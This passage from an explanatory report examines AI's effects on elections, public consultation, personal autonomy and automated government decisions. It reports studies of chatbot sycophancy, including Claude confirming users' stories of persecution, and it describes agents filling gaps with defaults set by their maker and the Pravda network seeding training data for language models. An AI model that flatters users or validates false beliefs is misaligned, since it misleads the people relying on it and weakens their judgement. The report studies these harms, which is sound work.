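| AI agents join a community unnoticed | In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members |
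| AI raises output without making propaganda less believable | In one state-backed campaign, output rose when the operators adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility |
| Many agents coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Simulations and technical components exist, but no clear case at scale |
| A false consensus changes public opinion | Nobody has demonstrated it for a swarm in a real election |

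The Reddit experiment shows how hard it is to notice a single well-written persona. But people reviewed the comments before posting them, and the accounts did not pretend to agree with one another. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect the first operations to be mixed, with people supplying the strategy and local knowledge while AI handles translation, variation and volume.

Swarms would face the same distribution problem that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. A thousand new accounts with no followers would mostly reach only each other, so the argument depends on whether agents can attract a real audience by being pleasant to interact with for months. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms would be more likely on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check who is posting, and that people may respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets.

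A swarm might still do harm without reaching most voters. In many African countries, the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda are more likely than other people to be online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists and policymakers who treat social media as a measure of public feeling could mistake a manufactured consensus for national opinion. A false claim could then reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth, without the clues that might have exposed it.

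Some operators may also be trying to influence future AI models. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training text for language models, so its claims could reappear in a chatbot's answers.

### Calling real evidence fake

As fakes improve, people can more easily deny things that really happened. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan count it among the real dangers of AI, even though they doubt that deepfakes sway elections. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at an airport near Detroit. Other footage showed the thousands of people who had attended.

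The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video. The video result is less reassuring now, because the experiments predate today's video generators and voters have much better reason to doubt what they see.

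Other research suggests that people already lean towards disbelief. Simon and Altay argue that voters are not gullible, citing a meta-analysis of experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants distinguished true news from false quite well, but when they were wrong, they more often rejected true stories than accepted false ones. General warnings about deepfakes could therefore do harm if they make people more suspicious of everything, including genuine evidence of misconduct.

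Voters don't have an easy way to check, either. The Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer free detection tools, and the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. In the accountability relation described earlier, the people judging need evidence they can agree is real. A politician who can cast doubt on that evidence may avoid the consequences without explaining themselves.

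### Machine-written public comments

False crowds can also appear in official proceedings. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant points. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names in favour of the existing rules, and a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million against them.

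Those comments did not require a language model, and many shared the same wording, which helped investigators find them. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed in 2019 that AI could remove this clue. He used GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, to write 1,001 distinct comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. His program submitted them to the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling his comments from human ones. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his.

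Identity checks would stop both floods, but they would not help in the case that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, where real citizens send comments that AI has drafted for them. An agency can protect itself better by weighing arguments instead of counting letters, since repeating an objection adds nothing to it. Officials still have to find the new arguments among the copies. AI can help by grouping comments by the point they make, but it might group an unusual comment, such as an engineer's report of a technical error, with the most similar common complaint.

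### Correcting falsehoods and helping people deliberate

The Brennan Center's results were much better for text than for images. Its researchers gave six chatbots false claims about topics such as rigged voting machines and noncitizen voting, modelled on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. None of the chatbots endorsed the claims, even under pressure, though they did make smaller mistakes. Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that ballots are only counted when party observers are present.

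Chatbots also answer most practical questions about voting correctly. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which answers about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5% to 8% is high when a wrong answer could keep someone from voting, but Pew found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Officials could reach people who don't use chatbots by using AI to adapt voting information to each district, if they had staff to check the results.

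AI may also help citizens work out what they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the draft with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticized that draft, and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

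That is a modest advantage over a human mediator, but the system could serve many more groups at once. It did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. The researchers had also recruited the participants. On an open website, the system would look for common ground among everyone who joined, including AI accounts, so organizers would have to verify participants or choose them by lot, as citizens' assemblies do.

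## How everyday use of AI affects personal autonomy

Politics is a tiny share of what people discuss with AI. They also ask about work, health, money and the people in their lives, and some now let AI act for them. This use can affect all three conditions of autonomy described earlier: competence, authenticity and real options. Researchers worry about hidden manipulation, flattery, the loss of skills, and agents that choose on a user's behalf. They have studied flattery most closely, with partly conflicting results.

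### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Persuasion offers reasons openly, while coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives and its victim knows it. Manipulation mainly damages authenticity, because the person thinks the decision was entirely their own but might stop wanting what they chose if they learned how they came to want it.

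Suppose a man's late-night messages to his AI assistant show that he worries about debt and makes hasty decisions when he is tired. The assistant is persuading him if it recommends a loan and sets out the costs. But if the company has tuned the assistant to suggest the loan after midnight, when he is more likely to agree, the company is manipulating him, even if every statement about the loan is true.

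AI assistants increasingly have access to users' personal information. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that the default model would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. OpenAI also added a control that shows some of the context behind an answer. That helps, but a user who sees that an answer drew on an old message about debt still doesn't know why the model recommended a particular loan.

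Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week covert campaign that had only a small effect. But they did not build their assistant to exploit each user's weaknesses, the practice that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe.

Flattery is a less clear case because it can arise without anyone planning it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Flattery can still be hidden from the person it affects. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users were unlikely to notice it as it happened.

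### Flattery

AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and praise its users *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

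The team then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. After eight exchanges, people in the flattering group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

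Flattery from a chatbot harms competence more than authenticity. A flattered person still acts on their own values, but understands less well what they did and how it looked to someone else. In a preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

The measured effects of longer use are modest. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterwards, the flattering group was slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent as much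 time with other people. The flattering group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of the drop in satisfaction.

Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them doesn't seem to stop the flattery from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Those warned that it might validate them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than people who saw no label. But they were no more willing to repair the relationship, and the warning did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

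The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, since the warnings could have reduced that conviction by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. But it still gives reason to doubt that disclosure restores autonomy, because if flattery sways people even when they know about it, its influence doesn't depend mainly on secrecy.

### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Cheng and colleagues compared one style of chatbot with another, so their experiments don't show whether people would be better off without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no AI, using 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as dividing savings among investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with a more flattering version or had no chat before making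 their final decision.

The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been with no chat. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more flattering version weakened this convergence, but it did not push people further apart than no advice did. By contrast, 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

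Participants seem to have used the information and discounted the slant. Their choices converged more when the model stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Choices also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because they had learned how much to discount the slant.

Both sets of findings can be right. A model can give an investor new facts, so even a slanted answer may teach them something. When a user asks about a quarrel, the model has only that user's account and can add little except a verdict. The findings also depend on what flattering advice is compared with. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less flattering chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a highly flattering one did. Flattering advice may therefore be better than no advice but worse than the advice a company could have provided.

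Companies may have little commercial reason to provide less flattering chatbots. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found an extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model. Both results could be true if ordinary models already flatter about as much as people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this explanation. Its participants rated an objective chatbot 0.78 points lower for respect than an ordinary one, on a five-point scale, but rated the ordinary one about the same as two flattering ones.

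On this evidence, models are unlikely to become steadily more flattering, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend among 102 other models. But a company that made its model more candid would risk annoying its users.

### How a rare harm adds up

Average effects are a poor guide to the worst cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over decisions that should express their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

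About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Claude more often validated what users already believed than invented falsehoods, which makes these cases an extreme form of flattery.

A small rate can still produce a large number of cases:

*affected conversations per day = rate × total conversations per day*

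At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 affected conversations daily. Sharma and colleagues assume the same volume, which they consider conservative. Their measured rates give these figures:

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
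| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |

The number of people affected depends on how the conversations are spread. If the 76,000 daily problem conversations fell at random among people who each had one conversation a day, about 24% of users would have at least one within a year (1 − 0.99924³⁶⁵). If the same people had them every day, only 76,000 people would be affected, but far more seriously. The harm is probably somewhat concentrated, because problem conversations were more common among vulnerable users and those dependent on the AI.

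About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone seeking personal advice.

The percentages are rough. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could have confused "moderate" with "severe" fairly often. The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The models are also a year old. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

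### Losing skills and becoming dependent

A person can also become less competent through lack of practice. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%.

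The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books, and they did not realize they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students with only books, so whether AI harmed learning depended on whether it left the students some of the work.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of their unassisted examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Because this was a before-and-after comparison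 and not a randomized trial, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

A small study found the opposite among beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved their later work. A system that points at a suspicious spot may teach a trainee where to look, whereas a student learns little from a chatbot that supplies the finished answer.

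Losing a skill is not always a loss of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In colonoscopy, randomized trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. But a doctor's loss of skill matters if the doctor needs that skill to recognize the system's mistakes or to work when the system is unavailable. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI.

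Evidence that chatbots cause emotional dependence is weaker. In a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes, the kind of chatbot use people were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

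### Agents that choose for the user

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice still has to make the decision, but a personal agent can make it for them. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts its user connects. It keeps working while the user is away and can either suggest the next step or complete it (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

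Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to order the week's groceries without specifying the shop, the brands or whether to pay more for organic food. The agent fills the gaps with defaults, some set by its maker and some learned in training. She approves the basket without much thought, because checking forty items would take the time she was trying to save. If the agent then treats those purchases as her preferences, it will repeat them, and after a few months her purchase history will suggest that she prefers a shop she never chose.

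Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. This protects the user from a purchase she would notice and reject, but not from missing out on alternatives that were never in the basket. She has fewer real options, and the recorded preferences are only partly her own.

OpenAI may have its own interest in the defaults. When it released an earlier agent in 2025, News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested charging a 2% fee on sales made through another of its tools. With such a fee, OpenAI would earn more when an agent bought more. Computing costs matter too. In November OpenAI began routing some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power, so it also influences which model makes the choices.

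It is still unclear how much AI agents change what people buy or do. OpenAI's LifeVal measures how well agents do errands such as ordering groceries and booking classes, but an agent can complete an errand without choosing what the user would have chosen.

The Claude conversations offer some evidence about more personal choices. Sharma and colleagues found users who repeatedly asked for romantic messages and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on when to send them. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and felt the words were not their own.

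### Choosing to rely on AI

Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that few people can afford a lawyer, a financial adviser and a personal assistant, and that AI gives them some of what all three provide. It widens their options and, on Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence, can improve their decisions. People have always relied on experts, and choosing whom to rely on is itself an exercise of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this and do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, and the researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

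The reply works only if people can judge the help they get and stop using it, as the woman with the accountant could in the earlier example. The evidence on whether they can judge it is mixed. Participants in the economic tasks corrected for flattery well enough to benefit from the advice. But the Turkish students didn't notice how little they had learned, and flattery apparently still swayed people who had read a warning about it.

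There is less evidence on whether people can stop relying on AI. The explicit warnings made users slightly less likely to say they would return, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, so some reliance seems to depend on not knowing what the chatbot is doing. Leaving a personal agent will probably be harder than leaving a chatbot, because the user would have to reconnect accounts and teach a new agent their habits.

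The reply is convincing for technical work and for decisions where AI supplies facts the user lacks, but much less so for students who are still learning a skill and for people who ask an AI to judge a quarrel after describing only one side.

### When many people rely on the same models

Individual dependence becomes a systemic risk when many people rely on a few models, because those people are then likely to make the same mistakes. Friends, relatives and professionals have different biases, which partly cancel out across a population. Switching to another assistant may not provide the same variety, since Cheng and colleagues found flattery widespread across models from several companies and described it as "a systemic risk to user judgment".

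If two neighbours in a dispute each consult a flattering chatbot, both may become more certain they are right and less willing to apologize. In the past, either might have asked a friend who would object, but that friend may now be consulting a similar chatbot.

When a company runs an AI agent, one decision it makes can affect all of the agent's users at once. If 10 million people each let the agent make one purchase a week, a new default that redirects 2% of those purchases to other sellers would move 200,000 sales a week. Each customer would have little reason to notice, and a seller who lost business might never learn why.

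Shared tools can also make people's work more alike. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which AI suggestions improved individual stories but made them more similar. It also describes a study in which Indian writers who used a text-suggestion system built on a Western model drifted towards Western styles. Each writer may be content with the result, but readers get less variety.

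Lost skills are a bigger problem when everyone has lost the same ones. If one doctor is out of practice, a colleague can take over, but if every doctor at a hospital relies on the same system, there may be no one who can take over during an outage.

The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured improved accuracy on average. But it also means that when a widely used model is wrong, its users will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and fewer of them will disagree strongly enough to expose the mistake.

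## Automated government decisions that citizens cannot contest

People can't ignore a benefits agency's decision the way they can ignore a chatbot's advice. When an agency automates its decisions, one mistake affects everyone whose circumstances fit the same pattern, and each person has to get it corrected alone. This happened in Australia and the Netherlands with fairly simple software. Governments now also use general-purpose AI models. In May 2026, an American court ruled on a case in which officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

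### One decision, from data to appeal

Suppose a woman who works irregular shifts receives a housing benefit, and the agency that pays it uses AI to look for overpayments.

1. The agency copies her annual earnings from the tax office. The figure is right, but it doesn't show which weeks she worked.
2. A model compares her file with past cases and gives it a high score for probable overpayment, without a reason.
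3. An official approves the debt. He has a long queue, and he must justify overruling the score but not accepting it.
4. She gets a notice with an amount and a deadline. It doesn't mention the annual figure, so she can't tell what to correct.
5. She appeals, and has to find payslips from four years ago. If she wins, the tribunal cancels her debt, but the model keeps flagging people like her.

The explanation is lost at the second step. The official doesn't know it, so he can't give it to her, and the tribunal has only his file to go on. Correction fails at the fifth step, because a successful appeal changes one decision but not the system that produced it.

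### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which critics named Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If a man earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six and truthfully reported no income, the system would assume he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Unless he could show otherwise, the government would bill him for benefits he had been entitled to.

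The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures average about A$4,100 claimed per person and nearly A$2,000 collected from each person who paid.

By Christmas 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring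 urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. The Royal Commission (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-instance rulings and that departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

Robodebt used crude technology, which the inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. People chose those rules, and the cabinet approved the scheme as a budget measure. The Federal Court said it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits don't earn a steady income.

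Some officials also misled those who might have stopped it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled another department while the proposal was on its way to cabinet. It also reports that in 2017 another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. The commission cleared four other people, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister. His failure to spot the misleading advice was due to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

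In Bovens's terms, the explanation and the judgement came eventually, but the consequences fell mostly on taxpayers. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. The government refunded the money and paid a settlement of A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who asked for an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

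### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it scored applications for risk with a model trained on past cases, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that officials got no explanation for a high score.

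The model caused only part of the harm. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee criticized ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. The government has since recognized well over 30,000 parents as victims.

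### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit under the president, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds scholarship. The grants were worth over $100 million. The judge's ruling in the resulting lawsuit, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the officials chose which grants to cancel.

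The agency's staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. To find more, a DOGE official named Justin Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a reason, in under 120 characters, and did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibit around a whale skeleton, because the visitor experience would be "inclusive", and for a project to digitize old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. Neither Fox nor his colleague read the grant applications.

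Nobody told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that the reasons came from ChatGPT. He objected that some of them showed no connection to DEI, but the two DOGE officials overruled him. They then sent the termination letters with his name typed at the bottom. The letters cited the agency's changed priorities and did not mention ChatGPT.

The court also nearly missed the use of AI. The government first handed over 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed how Fox had used ChatGPT.

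McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported. She refused to treat the software as separate from the officials who used it, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", but she did not hold that agencies may never use AI this way.

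The grantees, who sued alongside national scholarly associations, won within 13 months. People on benefits seldom have such allies. In the Robodebt case, the Federal Court thought it unlikely that anyone could have sued without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won.

### Authoritarian practices inside democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) asked in *From Democracies to Autocracies* whether AI systems in democracies share features with those that authoritarian governments use. They used procurement notices, audits, leaked material and press investigations to follow six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use. At each stage they looked for features that support authoritarian practices, such as weakened oversight or safeguards that exist only on paper.

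| System | Where | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Police must log a reason for each search, but often write one too vague to audit |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Operators have wide discretion, under a patchwork of recommendations |
| SlimmeCheck, for welfare fraud | Amsterdam | In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
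| Lavender, for military targets | Israel, used in Gaza | Press investigations describe 20-second checks; the military says analysts verify targets |
| IJOP, a policing platform | Xinjiang, China | It pools data on Uyghurs and applies simple rules to decide whom to detain |
| Sfera, for paying metro fares by face | Moscow | Police used it to detain people who had joined protests |

The same kinds of features appeared under both types of government, and they did not require especially capable AI. Sania and colleagues also found that a decentralized system can be as hard to control as a centralized one. Each of Flock's customers, which include businesses and homeowners' associations, owns the data collected locally, so no single body is clearly responsible for misuse.

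The study counts both inconsistent procedures in a British police van and mass detention in Xinjiang as enabling authoritarian practices, so it does not show that the six systems do comparable harm. The researchers picked systems with enough public information in English and left features that restrain abuse for later work. The cases show that safeguards can fail in a democracy, but six cases chosen this way can't show how common the problem is or how likely a democracy is to slide further toward authoritarianism.

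### What a human reviewer can do

Many laws and policies respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve automated decisions, but this is hard when there are so many. If an official had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, the government would have needed about 270 full-time staff and lost much of the promised saving.

Reviewers may also defer to an algorithm's advice, though the evidence for this is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and reported in 2023 that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because an algorithm can score every file for almost nothing, while few agencies could afford an expert's opinion on each one. In the grants case, McMahon noted that the government could not name one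 grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

A reviewer can also end up taking the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator is often held responsible, even if they had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker with four minutes per file is in that position. McDonald was in a similar position, because his name was on letters he had not written and he could not change the decisions they described.

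Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and that the planned human review works in practice, and then seek public approval.

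Green's criticism is strongest when an official only signs off at the end of the process. Review is more likely to work when the official sees the evidence before the score, has time to make enquiries and is not penalised for disagreeing. An agency can test its reviewers by including cases it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. A person can also find out things the data leaves out. One phone call to the woman with irregular shifts would have settled which weeks she worked. AIhub notes that checking discrepancies and contacting people was a compliance officer's job, and Robodebt automated much of that work away.

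### Who answers for a wrong decision

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can act in ways nobody could predict or control, so nobody can fairly be blamed. The case of the woman's housing benefit seems to fit, since everyone involved has an excuse that is partly true. The developer never knew that an agency would use its model on benefits, and the supplier adapted the model to the agency's specifications. The agency relied on the supplier's tests, and the official relied on the score.

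However, the documented cases don't support Matthias's argument. Robodebt's flaw was predictable from arithmetic, and the government already had a duty to ensure it had a legal basis for each debt. Officials failed in that duty, and the people affected could not enforce it for years. In the grants case, DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, so McMahon could easily identify who was responsible.

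Even when an error is hard to foresee, the law can specify who must correct it. Employers often have to pay for an employee's mistake even when they did nothing wrong. A legislature could likewise make an agency responsible for every decision issued in its name, and leave it to recover the cost from its supplier. The gap in correction and compensation is therefore mostly a failure to assign or enforce duties. There may still be nobody who deserves punishment if everyone took reasonable care and the model made a bizarre error anyway, but the same can happen when people make the decisions.

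An agency can explain a decision only if its supplier lets it see how the system works. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* gives the example of COMPAS, proprietary software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the software was opaque but rejected a challenge to its use.

With general-purpose models, the supplier can also change the system after the agency has bought it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Caseworkers using that model could have had a more agreeable assistant one week and a less agreeable one the next, without any decision by their agency. A tribunal hearing an appeal a year later might be unable to rerun the decision.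 Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this dependence "rentership", because the companies that supply the infrastructure keep control of it. The case for this danger still rests more on argument than on documented examples. An agency can protect itself by contracting for fixed versions, full logs and a right to inspect, and by keeping a second supplier available.

### The case for automated decisions

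Human officials are often inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), three American law professors found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. An automated system that applied one rule to everybody would at least remove that disparity. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, told the Robodebt inquiry that traceable automated systems can help agencies give reasons and handle appeals. The centre considered them best suited to prescriptive rules and warned against letting them replace officials' discretion.

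Automated systems can also be easier to test than human caseworkers, whom few governments test as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck. The city tried out the system before relying on it and worked with outside evaluators on the results. After bias audits, officials dropped it, citing data showing that it performed worse than the existing process.

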